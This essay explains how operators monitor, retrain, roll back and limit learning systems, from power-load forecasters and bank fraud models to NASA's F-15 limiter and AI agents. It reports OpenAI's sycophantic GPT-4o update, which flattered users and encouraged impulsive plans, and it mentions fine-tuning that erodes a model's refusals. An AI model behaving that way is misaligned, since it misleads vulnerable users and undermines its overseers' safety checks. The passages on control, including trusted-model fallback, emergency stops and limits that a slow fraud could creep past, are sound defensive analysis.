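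Anthropic promised to run more sensitive evaluations continuously on the live service, and it added a test for unexpected characters. The programmer Mike Hearn, quoted in InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), objected that the compiler fault called for ordinary automated software tests rather than more evaluations. He was partly right, because engineers can check exactly whether a piece of code keeps the most probable token, without judging the quality of any text. But this fault came and went depending on which other operations ran nearby, so a test of that code alone might have passed.

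The new measures did not prevent a similar episode the following spring. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes in March and April 2026 that made its programming tool, Claude Code, worse:

- On 4 March, Anthropic reduced the default amount of reasoning to make answers faster. Its tests had shown a slight loss of quality, which it accepted, but users did not.
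- On 26 March, a fault began to delete Claude's earlier reasoning at every step in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, so Claude seemed forgetful. This got past code reviews, automated tests and staff use.
- On 16 April, a new instruction to keep answers short made Claude's code worse. Weeks of testing had shown no decline, but a broader set of evaluations later found a 3% drop in one of them.

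Again, the company's evaluations and its own use of the product did not at first reproduce what users were reporting. This was partly because staff were using versions with other experiments switched on, one of which hid the fault in most sessions. Anthropic now wants more of its staff to use exactly the version that customers have. The first change was a different kind of failure, because the tests had worked but the company had misjudged how much its customers cared about the loss.

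### Tracking a model from outside

A company that builds on someone else's model can't see the developer's list of changes. *Silent Updates* (2026) examines whether outsiders can tell from public documents when a model has changed. If they can't, an auditor may approve one version while customers use another.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, developed a very cheap check for changes. Some services return the probabilities that the model gave to its most likely next tokens. The researchers send the single letter "x", ask for one token in reply, and repeat this ten times. Later they do the same again and calculate:

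S = average over tokens of |mean log probability before − mean log probability after|

The probabilities vary a little even when nothing has changed, because different servers and other users' requests affect the arithmetic. To allow for this, the software shuffles the 20 replies into two random groups many times and counts how often the difference between the groups is at least as large as S. If shuffling almost never produces such a large difference, something has probably changed.

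In tests on five small open models, the method could detect a single step of additional training. Chauvin and colleagues compared it with repeatedly asking a model the same 100 algebra questions. Their method was slightly better at telling changed models from unchanged ones, though the difference may be due to chance. Hourly checks for a year would cost about $0.14 at the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, compared with $332 for the algebra questions.

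The researchers then checked 189 services from ten providers every hour for more than four months and found 37 likely changes. They needed a strict threshold for flagging a change because the hourly checks added up to more than 500,000 tests, and a false-alarm rate of 1% would have produced over 5,000 false alarms.

Only 23% of the services available through OpenRouter, a large gateway, returned the necessary probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) studies the harder case of a customer with no special access, who also has to balance false alarms, missed changes and cost.

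A change detector of this kind does not measure quality, so it could raise an alarm for a harmless new graphics chip. It could also miss a fault that affects few requests. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong server, ten test requests have only an 8% chance of including at least one misrouted request. The detector also tests only the service it is connected to. The faults of spring 2026 affected Claude Code but not Anthropic's developer interface, so a check through that interface would have missed them. Chauvin and colleagues mention three incidents in 2025 in which altered instructions changed how xAI's model Grok behaved on the social network X. A check of Grok's developer interface could easily have missed those too.

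To find out whether a change matters, a company has to test the tasks it cares about. In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti and Oyinloye (2026) recommend grouping tests by the kind of harm a failure would cause. They compared several versions of language models and found declines in particular areas that did not show in the overall scores. Suppose a shop runs 1,000 test questions, 50 of them about refunds. If the share of correct refund answers falls from 96% to 70%, the overall score drops by only 1.3 percentage points, which looks like chance. A separate refund score shows the 26-point drop on the day of the update, before any customer complains.

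## Retraining and replacing a model in use

An operator can retrain a network when its performance declines. Most operators kept a network's weights fixed and replaced the network at intervals, but a few let it keep adjusting its weights as new answers came in.

A frozen network stays the same as the version engineers tested, but it goes out of date until they replace it. If the network keeps learning in use, it can adapt to a change within days, but earlier test results then apply to an older version. The choice depends largely on how soon the correct answers for new cases become available and how far the operator can trust them.

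### Electricity demand, where the answer arrives within a day

Load forecasting suited continual learning unusually well. A utility learns the true demand for each hour within a day, regardless of what it forecast, whereas a bank that blocks a payment may never learn whether the payment was fraudulent. Electricity customers also have no reason to trick the forecaster. Errors cost money because a utility uses the forecast to decide how much spare generating capacity to keep running, but its staff can correct the plan during the day.

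In a 1991 test on one utility's data, a neural network's forecasts of electricity demand 24 hours ahead were wrong by 2.06% on average, compared with 4.22% for the technique then in use.

ANNSTLF, the forecaster that spread to 35 utilities, came from Southern Methodist University and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which sponsored it. An early version had separate groups of networks for weekly, daily and hourly trends, and combined their forecasts with adaptive filters. It also adjusted the networks' weights during operation in response to its latest errors. Khotanzad and colleagues tested the 1997 version on data from ten utilities. They found that engineers setting it up for a new utility had to train the weights on that utility's data but otherwise change only the number of hidden elements.

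The third version was simpler. According to Khotanzad and colleagues, one network forecast the load and another forecast the change in load, and the software adjusted how it combined the two. The networks are likely to make errors at different times. If a large factory opens, yesterday's load already includes it, so a forecast of the change from yesterday is soon right again, while forecasts from a network that has learned the usual load for a Tuesday in May will stay too low for longer. After an odd day, such as one with a big power cut, the forecast based on the change is more likely to be wrong, because it starts from an unusual load.

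A simple way to combine two forecasts is to weight each by one divided by the square of its recent average error. Suppose the base network has recently been wrong by an average of 3% and the change network by 2%. Their weights are then 31% and 69%. If they forecast 5,000 and 5,300 megawatts, the combined forecast is about 5,208. The weights change as the recent errors change, while the networks themselves stay the same.

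Holidays were harder to forecast because each comes only once a year, so a network has few examples to learn from. The third version of ANNSTLF first estimated the holiday's peak demand separately, by weighted interpolation, and then reshaped the network's forecast to fit that peak. For example, if the network forecasts a peak of 10,000 megawatts for an ordinary Thursday and the estimated Christmas peak is 8,000, the simplest reshaping multiplies each hour's forecast by 0.8. The software should also keep Christmas out of the ordinary updates, or the network will forecast too little demand for the following Thursday.

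EPRI explains that the system had a separate temperature network, which used the previous day's hourly temperatures and the next day's predicted high and low to produce a temperature for each hour. The third version also adjusted the temperature for humidity and wind. None of this could correct a bad weather forecast. If each degree of heat adds 1.5% to demand and the predicted temperatures are 4 degrees too low, demand will be about 6% above the forecast even if the load network is perfect. The software should therefore train the load network on the measured temperatures afterwards, because otherwise it will adjust the network to compensate for the weather service's error.

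Another approach was to choose new training data for each forecast. *Short-term load forecasting with local ANN predictors* describes training several small networks on the past days most similar to the day ahead and averaging their forecasts. On data from two US utilities, this was about as accurate as similar techniques. The method suits an unusual cold spell, when a cold week from three years ago may be more useful than last week's mild days. It can't help much with a heat wave hotter than any on record, because there are no similar days to train on.

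### Bad data and forgotten skills

A network that learns quickly from good data also learns quickly from bad data. Suppose the software removes a fixed share λ of the forecast's error each day. After a lasting change in demand, the error that remains after n days is:

remaining error = original error × (1 − λ)ⁿ

If demand rises by 5% and λ is 0.2, the forecast is only about 0.5% too low after ten days. With λ at 0.02, it is still 4.1% too low. But if a faulty meter reports demand 30% below its true level for one day, the next forecast is 6% too low with λ at 0.2 and only 0.6% too low with λ at 0.02.

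The software could set aside any reading far from the forecast until a person has checked it. That catches faulty meters, but it also delays learning from a real jump in demand. Correct readings can also make forecasts worse. After a storm cuts off a third of a utility's customers, the meters correctly show low demand, but a model trained on those readings could forecast too little demand once power is restored.

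In many other applications, people have a reason to supply bad data on purpose. If a fraud-detection network updates every night, a thief could make a series of small, legitimate purchases that resemble a planned fraud, so that the network learns to treat the pattern as normal.

New training can also make a network fail on cases it used to get right, even when every new example is correct. For example, suppose a network computes only the sum w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, with both weights at 1. An old case has inputs (1, 1) and the right answer is 2, which the network gives. A new case has inputs (1, 0) and the right answer is 0, but the network gives 1. Training on the new case alone changes only w₁, because x₂ is zero. Lowering w₁ to 0 fixes the new case, but the network now answers 1 in the old case. Training on both cases together would find weights of 0 and 2, which give the right answer in each.

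McCloskey and Cohen demonstrated the problem in 1989 by training a network to add one to single digits and then to add two. The network soon lost the sums it had learned first, an effect that became known as catastrophic forgetting. In load forecasting, a network that has trained only on summer days since June may be worse in December than it was the previous winter, and nobody will notice until cold weather arrives.

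The usual protection is to keep some old examples in the training data, as Pomerleau did with his road images. The operator can also test the network on a fixed set of old cases after every update, including winter days even when it is July, and reject the update if the results get worse. That makes a continually learning network more like a frozen one that the operator replaces every night after a short test.

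Language models can lose skills in the same way. Qi and colleagues found in 2023 that further training on harmless examples could make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. A company that trains a model further on its customer-service records should therefore repeat the safety tests as well as test how well the model handles customer service.

### Choosing the data for a replacement

An operator who replaces a frozen network has to decide how far back the training data should go. Old data may describe habits that customers or thieves have since given up. Recent data are more relevant but scarcer, and rare cases may be missing. If a bank sees 30 frauds of some unusual type in a year, three months of data will contain only about seven or eight.

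The operator can train one network on the last six months, another on the last year and a third on the last three years, then test them all on the months that follow. The training period can also differ by type of case. For example, a bank can use ordinary purchases from the last six months and a rare type of fraud from the last three years, provided it corrects the scores for the changed proportions. It also has to leave out the latest weeks because complaints about them are still coming in.

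### Running the old and new models on the same cases

Banks often call the model in use the champion and its proposed replacement the challenger. Both score the same live cases, but only the champion's scores affect customers. Once the true outcomes are known, the bank compares the two models.

Using the same cases makes the comparison more sensitive, because cases that both models get right, or both get wrong, reveal nothing about which is better. Only the disagreements matter:

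z = (c − b) / √(b + c)

Here c is the number of cases that only the challenger got right, and b is the number that only the champion got right. A z above about 2 is unlikely to be due to chance. Suppose the champion gets 95.0% of 10,000 cases right and the challenger gets 95.6% of the same cases right, with b = 90 and c = 150. Then z is 3.9, which is strong evidence that the challenger is better. If each model were tested on a separate 10,000 cases, the same percentages would give a z of only about 2.

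The comparison can still unfairly favour the champion, because the bank may never learn whether the payments the champion blocked were fraudulent unless it releases a random share of them.

A better average can also hide a serious decline. In this invented example, a bank tests both models on 99,000 card purchases and 1,000 large transfers. A mistake costs $20 on a purchase and $2,000 on a transfer:

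| | Champion | Challenger |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on purchases | 1,980 (2.0%) | 1,485 (1.5%) |
| Errors on large transfers | 10 (1.0%) | 40 (4.0%) |
| All errors | 1,990 (1.99%) | 1,525 (1.53%) |
| Cost of errors on purchases | $39,600 | $29,700 |
| Cost of errors on large transfers | $20,000 | $80,000 |
| Total cost | $59,600 | $109,700 |

The challenger makes 23% fewer mistakes than the current model, but its mistakes cost 84% more. A bank that compared only the overall error rates would switch to the challenger and lose more money.

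The difference on transfers is too large to be due to chance. At most 50 transfers were misclassified by only one of the models, so z is at least 4.2 in the champion's favour. But if the test had included only 100 transfers, the bank might have seen one error against four and reasonably ignored the difference. It should decide in advance which kinds of case are costly to get wrong, collect enough of each, and set a limit on how much worse the challenger may do on any of them. In this example, the cheapest solution may be to use the challenger for purchases and keep the champion for transfers.

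### New thresholds and a way back

A score of 900 from a new model may not indicate the same risk as a 900 from the old one. If the champion scores 0.5% of payments above 900 and the challenger scores 2% above it, keeping the old threshold would quadruple the analysts' work. It would also make the comparison unfair, since a model that flags four times as many payments will usually catch more fraud. The bank should use one group of labelled cases to set the challenger's threshold so that it also flags 0.5%, then compare the two models on another group. It can then use the costs of errors and referrals to decide whether to keep flagging 0.5%.

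The bank also needs to be able to go back to the old model, which engineers call a rollback. To do this, it has to restore the old weights and thresholds, the code that prepares the inputs, and any running averages the model depends on. If the new model uses a different kind of customer profile and the bank stops updating the old ones, a rollback after two months will leave the old model using profiles that are two months out of date. The bank can avoid this by keeping the old model scoring payments in the background for a while.

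A network that keeps learning needs saved copies from many dates. If a faulty meter has fed it bad data for three weeks, yesterday's copy is no use. A rollback also won't help if the world has changed, because the old version is still out of date.

### What US bank supervisors expected

In April 2011 two US bank supervisors, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), put much of this practice into written guidance. The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), known as SR 11-7, covered any method that turned data into quantitative estimates, not only neural networks. Banks were to review every model at least once a year, and to adjust, recalibrate or rebuild any model whose results stayed outside limits set in advance.

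OCC (2011), the full text issued to the OCC's own banks, describes the champion and challenger test under the name "parallel outcomes analysis". A bank compares the forecasts of the original and adjusted models with what really happened. If the adjusted model doesn't do better, it probably needs more changes, or a complete redesign, before it replaces the original. This advice is sound, but it doesn't define "better", so the bank in the example above could have counted errors and approved the wrong model.

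The OCC also wanted people with no stake in the result to review significant changes before they took effect, and to have the authority to challenge the developers. It usefully suggested counting how often staff overrule a model, which a bank can do from the first day, long before most of the labels arrive. If staff overrule the model often, or if their decisions regularly turn out better than the model's, it probably needs rebuilding.

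The guidance lasted 15 years, until the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced it on 17 April 2026 with a shorter and looser text, aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The new text drops the yearly minimum for reviews, and its section on outcomes analysis leaves out the parallel test of old and new models. Banks should still generally validate a model before first using it, but in urgent cases they can use it before validation if they monitor it more closely or limit its use. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, though they can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

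The new guidance still covers older kinds of neural network, such as fraud detectors, but excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". A bank that replaces the language model behind its customer service therefore has to work out its own controls. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) said the agencies planned to ask for information about banks' use of AI, including both excluded kinds. The exclusion is understandable because the guidance is built around quantitative estimates, but the parts of the 2011 text about independent review, logged changes and parallel tests don't depend on the model producing a number.

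### Changes to medical devices approved in advance

Medical regulation started out stricter. Manufacturers generally have to apply to FDA again to change a device already on the market, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. This protects patients from untested updates, but it also discourages manufacturers from retraining a network that has gone out of date. Healthcare Dive, reporting on FDA's new policy in December 2024, described the AI devices then on sale as "locked", meaning they could not adapt over time.

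A 2022 law lets manufacturers avoid this by using a predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer describes its future changes, how it will test them and what could go wrong, and FDA reviews the plan together with the device. The manufacturer can then make those changes without another application. FDA's current advice on these plans is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025).

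In the December 2024 version, FDA recommends that the plan name what will trigger retraining, such as a certain amount of new data or a drift in the inputs, and state in advance the results an update must achieve. If an update fails and the manufacturer can't resolve the failure, it must record the result and not release the update. The manufacturer also has to explain how it will stop a gain in sensitivity from causing an unacceptable loss of specificity, and how it will protect the data from tampering. Changes may be automatic, but FDA suggests setting clear boundaries on them.

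The best idea in the guidance is that the manufacturer should compare each new version with both the original device and the previous version. Suppose a device originally finds 90% of cancers, and an update passes if it loses less than 1 percentage point. Five updates that each lose 0.8 points would all pass if compared only with the previous version, but the device would end up finding only 86%. A comparison with the original would reveal the decline. If earlier updates had instead raised the figure to 94%, a new version that found 90% would match the original but be worse than the device doctors were already using.

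Few manufacturers have adopted these plans. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) examined the AI devices that FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 of 794 (5.4%) had a plan, according to Eglovitch (2026) in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. The researchers call this a possible missed opportunity and say the barriers have not yet been identified. Perhaps many manufacturers don't expect to retrain often enough to justify the work, or find it difficult to specify changes years ahead. It is also unclear from the count how many of the 43 devices have been updated under their plans, so there is little evidence yet on whether the updates keep devices accurate.

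### The GPT-4o update that flattered its users

In April 2025 OpenAI replaced the version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version was sycophantic, flattering people and also encouraging their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually full account of how this version got through the company's checks.

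The update combined several changes, including better use of customers' feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

| Check before release | Result |
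|---|---|
| Automated tests of ability and behaviour | Generally good |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new version |
| Conversations with expert testers | Some felt that its behaviour was slightly off |
| Test for sycophancy | None existed in the release process |

OpenAI also ran safety tests that could block a release, but these mostly covered malicious users and high-stakes questions on subjects such as suicide and health.

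The company chose the good numbers over the testers' unease, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The testers' warning was vague, however. None of them had explicitly mentioned sycophancy, and some were more worried about the change in tone and style. If a company blocked every release whose tone somebody disliked, it would release very little. It would have been better to ask the testers for the conversations that had bothered them, write a few hundred similar ones, and have people compare the old and new answers without knowing which was which. That might have delayed the update by a week.

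The small trial was a kind of champion and challenger test, and it failed because of what it measured. OpenAI judged the versions by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and how much people used them. It had trained the new version partly on the same kind of ratings. If people tend to reward flattery, this training makes the model more flattering, and the flattery then raises its scores in the trial. Including more users in the trial would have made OpenAI more confident in the same wrong conclusion.

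Separate results for each kind of conversation, as in the bank's table, might not have been enough either. Someone in distress may give a thumbs-up to an answer that supports a bad decision. The bank could rely on its labels because whether a transfer is fraudulent doesn't depend on how anyone feels about it. OpenAI needed people outside the conversation to judge whether the advice was good.

The rollback worked better. OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April, finished on Friday, and by Sunday saw that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions, which quickly reduced the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable. The problem became clear within three days, so a slower release would have exposed fewer people.

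Afterwards OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat behaviour problems, including deception, unreliability and personality, as reasons to block a release even when user trials looked good. It also planned to give more weight to expert testers, let volunteers try some updates early, and announce even small changes. It had released this update unannounced because it expected the effect to be subtle. OpenAI kept at least part of the first promise, since its August 2025 system card for GPT-5 includes a sycophancy test, on which the new model did better than GPT-4o. Outsiders have more difficulty checking whether a tester's doubts can now stop a release, because companies seldom announce the updates they decide not to make.

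## Limits outside the network and return to conventional control

OpenAI took about a day to restore the earlier version of GPT-4o. A bad control command can overload an aircraft's structure within seconds, so NASA needed a much faster safeguard for the neural network on its modified F-15. The Aston team's assessment method excluded networks that keep learning in use and networks that help to control a machine directly, and NASA's network did both. NASA's engineers could not test the final weights before take-off because the weights would change in the air, so they put limits around the network instead.

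### Learning to fly a damaged aircraft

The programme aimed to help pilots keep control after damage or a failure. Bosworth, in *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft*, gives the example of an aircraft lost in 1984. Its wings changed sweep angle without the matching transfer of fuel, which made it too unstable for its control system to handle.

NASA began cautiously, with a network trained in advance on the F-15's aerodynamic data. FlightGlobal reports that it flew 15 times in four weeks and worked well overall, although some pilots found it "a bit sloppy". The second-generation network, which flew from 2006, learned in the air. Conventional software compared the aircraft's motion with the motion the pilot had asked for and calculated a correction, and the network added a further correction of its own:

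added command = w₁B₁ + w₂B₂ + … + wₙBₙ

rate of change of w = −G × (Z × B + L × |Z| × w)

The B's are inputs such as the pilot's commands and sensor readings. Z is a learning signal calculated from the remaining error, G sets the speed of learning, and L pulls the weights back towards zero so they don't grow without limit. The software repeated the calculation 80 times a second. It used only 23 weights, seven for pitch, six for roll and ten for yaw.

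The F-15's ordinary control software ran on four duplicate computers, so a fault in one would show up as a disagreement with the others. The network ran on a single processor. Larson and colleagues explain that this kept the hardware and software simpler but added risk, because there was no duplicate to expose a fault. The team therefore assumed that the network's commands could go wrong at any moment and put the safeguards in the four flight computers. Boeing supplied the flight control software and the Institute for Scientific Research supplied the network, according to Bosworth's *F-15 IFCS*.

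The design came with a mathematical proof that the weights and the tracking error would stay within some bounds. Even if such a proof is correct, the bounds may be too wide to protect the airframe. Burken and Larson (2009) say in *Verification and Validation of Adaptive and Intelligent Systems with Flight Test Results* that the project tried to establish stability with the same kind of mathematics, but that the result "was not conclusive". The safety argument eventually relied on limiting the commands that the single processor could send to the flight computers.

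### Fixed limits that tripped too late

The worst failure the team considered was a hardover, a command that moves a control surface rapidly to an extreme position and holds it there. The pilots also required that switching the network off not change the aircraft's acceleration by more than 2 g vertically or 0.5 g sideways from steady flight, where 1 g is the acceleration due to gravity.

The first monitor compared the aircraft's state with a list of fixed limits. Before engaging the network, the pilot chose a narrow or a wide set. These are some of them:

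| | Narrow set | Wide set |
|---|---|---|
| Vertical acceleration | −1 to 2.1 g | −2 to 5 g |
| Sideways acceleration | up to 0.5 g | up to 1 g |
| Roll rate | up to 75° per second | up to 300° per second |
| Angle of attack | −4° to 12° | −4° to 12° |
| Altitude | 15,000 to 35,000 feet | 15,000 to 35,000 feet |

If any reading left its range, the flight computers disengaged the network and returned to the conventional control laws. This protection failed in two simulations. In the first, engineers inserted a hardover that pitched the nose up. The monitor tripped at 6 g, but the aircraft was already rotating so fast that its momentum carried it to about 10.5 g. In the second, the hardover was in roll, and the monitor never tripped because the sideways acceleration stayed below the limit. Larson and colleagues judged both responses unacceptable.

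The monitor measured the effects of a bad command, which appear only after the aircraft has begun to move. Lower limits would have tripped sooner, but also during the 3 g and 4 g turns that the test programme required, so the team needed to act on the command itself.

### The floating limiter

A simple cap on the network's commands would not have been enough. After a serious failure the network might need to give large commands to keep the aircraft level, and a cap high enough to allow these would also let through a dangerous jump. The team's answer was a floating limiter, which restricts how far a command can move in a short time:

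1. The flight computers place a window around the network's current command. Inside the window, the command can change as fast as it likes.
2. The window follows the command, but only at a limited speed, called the drift rate.
3. If the command reaches the edge of the window, the computers pass on the value at the edge instead. They also signal the network to stop learning and start a timer.
4. If the command is still at the edge when the time runs out, the computers return to the conventional laws. If it has moved back inside, the timer resets.
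5. A fixed outer range surrounds the window, and a command that leaves this range disengages the network.

A clipped command corrects less of the error than the network's calculation assumes, so the error would persist. Without the signal to stop learning, the weights would keep growing in response.

Napolitano, Perhinschi and colleagues (2004), in *Addressing Control Research Issues Leading to Piloted Simulations*, give the rule for the window's upper edge, and the lower edge mirrors it:

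upper edge now = the smaller of (command + d) and (previous upper edge + r × time step)

Here d is the distance from the command to the edge, and r is the drift rate. The network's commands were angular accelerations. For pitch, Larson and colleagues list d as 52 degrees per second squared, the timer as 0.1 seconds and the outer range as 300. Before any failure, r was only 1 degree per second squared per second.

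Suppose a fault makes the pitch command jump from 0 to 250. The limiter passes on 52, and a tenth of a second later, when the window has hardly moved, it disengages the network. If the aircraft responded exactly as commanded, its nose would by then be rotating at about 5 degrees per second, compared with 25 and still accelerating under the full command. The computers then faded to the conventional control laws over one second, because an abrupt switch could have jolted the aircraft.

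The same tight window would have disengaged the network whenever it responded to a real failure, so the limiter had three settings. It was tightest before a failure, looser for three seconds while the aircraft adjusted, and looser still afterwards. With the mildest failure setting, the drift rate for pitch rose from 1 to 50 and then to 90. At 90, a wrong command that grew by 80 every second could reach the outer limit of 300 in under four seconds without ever touching the window's edge. The limiter therefore protected best against sudden faults in an undamaged aircraft, and less well against slower faults after a failure.

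The limiter also kept the pilot from pulling the stick back faster than the window could drift. Larson and colleagues considered this a reasonable compromise because the pilot could still perform normal manoeuvres.

Napolitano's team at West Virginia University had first considered a more elaborate monitor. It sorted possible problems into nine categories, and on a yellow warning it could remove the simulated failure while leaving the experimental controller on. The researchers examined 36 signals from the network and its tracking errors and found none redundant, since any of them could be the first to reveal a problem. They still cut the list to six, because NASA had to validate the monitor too. They argued that tighter settings on those six could make up for the slower detection, but with more false alarms.

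### A fault every half second

To test the limiter, engineers simulated the manoeuvres planned for flight, including full rolls and steadily tightening turns. They ran each manoeuvre to the end many times, inserting a hardover half a second later each time, so a 20-second manoeuvre took 40 runs. A computer model estimated the load on different parts of the airframe in each run. The team set the pass mark at 80% of the design limit load, which is the greatest load the structure is meant to carry in service. The remaining 20% allowed for errors in the model and uncertainty about the network.

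In the original nose-up test, the floating limiter held the peak to about 2.3 g instead of 10.5 g. That is 1.3 g above level flight, well within the pilots' requirement. Larson and colleagues also report two tests that combined a hardover with a simulated failure:

| | Canard failure | Jammed stabilator |
|---|---|---|
| Peak acceleration without the limiter | 11 g | 8.5 g |
| Peak acceleration with it | about 2.5 g | about 2.5 g |
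| Forward fuselage load without it | over 200% of design limit | over 150% |
| Forward fuselage load with it | well below 80% | well below 80% |

Canards are small control surfaces ahead of the wings, and stabilators are the movable tail surfaces that control pitch and help with roll.

In a few cases with the most severe failures, the limiter was "too efficient" and disengaged the network within a few cycles of switching on or in the middle of a manoeuvre. The team reran these cases with stick movements recorded from human pilots instead of programmed ones, and the problem disappeared because the pilots compensated for the aircraft's reduced stability. The team used the same fix for some conditions that had exceeded the 80% load limit.

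Replacing programmed inputs with a pilot's was a legitimate correction because human inputs are more realistic, but the team did this only for cases that had failed. A condition that passed with programmed inputs might have failed with a pilot's. The runs also tested only one kind of fault, a sudden extreme command. They are strong evidence about that fault at any point in a manoeuvre, but little evidence about a command that is slightly wrong for a long time.

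### Results in the air

In the 2006 flights, the pilot or flight test engineer needed up to 14 switch and button presses to engage the network with a simulated failure. The control room cleared each selection beforehand and confirmed it afterward from the aircraft's instruments. *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System* reports that every transition into and out of the experimental mode was benign. Burken and Larson report that the floating limiter had disengaged the network 14 times by 2009, but they don't separate real faults from false alarms.

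The team had also wanted the flight computers to calculate structural loads in real time and disengage the network if any grew too large, but the computers didn't have enough memory. Engineers instead chose manoeuvres whose predicted loads stayed within 70% of the design limit, and monitored the loads from the control room. Loads on the ailerons, the control surfaces on the wings, reached 84% of the limit. The margin was large enough to cover the prediction error, but the error suggests that an onboard monitor based on the same predictions would have been unreliable. The team also concluded this, because they had needed to adjust the load model after flights.

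The safeguards worked better than the network did. Two pilots rated the aircraft on the Cooper-Harper scale, which runs from 1 (best) to 10 (worst). When engineers froze the left stabilator, the network generally improved the pitch response but tended to make the aircraft oscillate in roll, because the pilot's corrections reinforced the motion they were meant to stop. One pilot rated roll control at 7 in two of three tests. The limiter was not meant to prevent this oscillation, since it was designed to let small, rapid movements through.

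Bosworth and Williams-Hayes (2007), in *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*, traced the strange roll response mainly to one weight. Another weight could have corrected the response, but a different safeguard had stopped that weight from adjusting. To keep the network from reacting to trivial errors, engineers had added dead zones, which ignored any error less than 20% above those seen in simulated flights of a healthy aircraft. The roll errors during the oscillation fell within these dead zones. Because the network had only 23 weights, the engineers could find the cause after landing, which nobody could do for a language model by inspecting its weights one at a time.

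Burken, Hanson and colleagues, in *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws*, found a deeper fault in the design. One of the network's inputs was almost a copy of its learning signal, so the weight on that input tended to grow in only one direction. A delay of about a twentieth of a second between the network and the flight computers kept producing errors that no weight could remove. As the weight grew, the aircraft began to oscillate, which produced more error and made the weight grow further.

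The redesigned network dropped that input, learned more slowly during abrupt manoeuvres, and shrank its weights slightly at every step. With a jammed stabilator, the average rating for precise formation flying was 4 without a network, worsened to 5 with the first version and improved to 3 with the new one. The largest roll error in a banking test fell from about 14 to 7 degrees per second. The improvement is probably real, since the ratings and measurements agree, but Burken and colleagues accept that they would need more ratings to be sure. Ratings can also improve because pilots learn. One pilot, flying without the network, rated precise flying with the jammed stabilator at 5 on his first attempt and 3 on his second.

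The first version had done better when engineers made the aircraft less stable by altering the canards. Bosworth measured the phase margin, the extra lag the controls can tolerate before the aircraft starts to oscillate. In the most severe case flown with the network, the margin was about 17 degrees without it and 46 with it. But the network's weights kept changing when the pilot repeated a test manoeuvre, and one reached its fixed limit. Bosworth warned that continued growth in the weights could eventually set off vibrations in the airframe.

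### When a fallback is safe

The F-15 could return safely to conventional control because a trusted controller was available and could take over within a fraction of a second, and because a few physical quantities were enough to detect most of the danger. If engineers know the acceleration and the load on each part of the structure, they can tell whether the aircraft is about to break without knowing why the network gave a command.

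The trusted controller must also be able to fly the aircraft in whatever condition it takes over. This was easier in the F-15 tests because the failures were artificial. In Napolitano's simulator, returning to the conventional laws also removed the simulated failure, and the flight team similarly describes a return to the "baseline aircraft". The conventional laws therefore took over a healthy F-15. If a stabilator had really jammed, they would have had to control the aircraft with the failure still present, which was the situation the network was designed for.

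Even though the failures were artificial, the return to conventional control limited the tests. The team ruled out freezing the stabilator further from its normal position because suddenly switching back to the baseline configuration would have jolted the aircraft too much. It also kept a wider distance than usual in formation flights. The flights are good evidence that NASA could experiment safely with a learning controller, but much weaker evidence that an airline could rely on the same fallback after real damage.

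### Outer limits on agents

Few agents have a conventional controller to take over from them. Companies use agents for tasks that no ordinary program can do, such as investigating a software fault or negotiating a delivery date, so the usual fallback is to stop and call a person. Stopping is harmless when the agent is drafting a report, but stopping halfway through moving customer records between two databases may leave some records in both and others in neither. The company can prevent this by making the move all-or-nothing, so that an interruption leaves the old records intact.

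A weaker model can sometimes take over from a stronger one. In 2023 Greenblatt, Shlegeris and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested having a less capable but more trusted model edit suspicious code from a stronger model. Like the conventional control laws on a damaged aircraft, the weaker model performs less well, but its users have more reason to trust it.

Speed is less of a problem for agents than for aircraft, because software can hold an agent's action before it takes effect. The F-15's first monitor could react only once the aircraft was moving. However, jobs an agent has scheduled and other agents it has started may carry on after it stops, so an emergency stop has to cancel them and withdraw the permissions they use.

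The third condition is the hardest to meet. Money spent, records deleted and messages sent are easy to count, and for these a floating limit works much as it did on the F-15. A shop's agent might normally pay out $400 an hour in refunds until a fault raises this to $5,000. A fixed limit of $10,000 a day would stop the agent after two hours, once it had paid out the full $10,000. A floating limit might hold refunds to $400 an hour above the recent level, or $800 an hour, and stop the agent after 15 minutes at that limit, when it had paid out about $200.

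This limit would also trip on the first morning of a product recall, when thousands of customers have a genuine claim. Staff who know about the recall can widen the window beforehand, as NASA did when it introduced a failure. Fraud is harder to deal with, because a fraudster could raise his claims a little each day and the window would move with them up to the fixed limit. The F-15 tests didn't have this problem, since nobody was trying to steer the network past its limiter.

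Many harms from agents have no such measure. A report with a false conclusion can be the same length as a correct one, and a line of code that exposes customers' passwords may look like any other. The company can limit where the agent sends the report or which systems run the code, but this only contains the damage. Finding the error requires a person or another program that can judge the work.

### The open boundary in the 2026 tests

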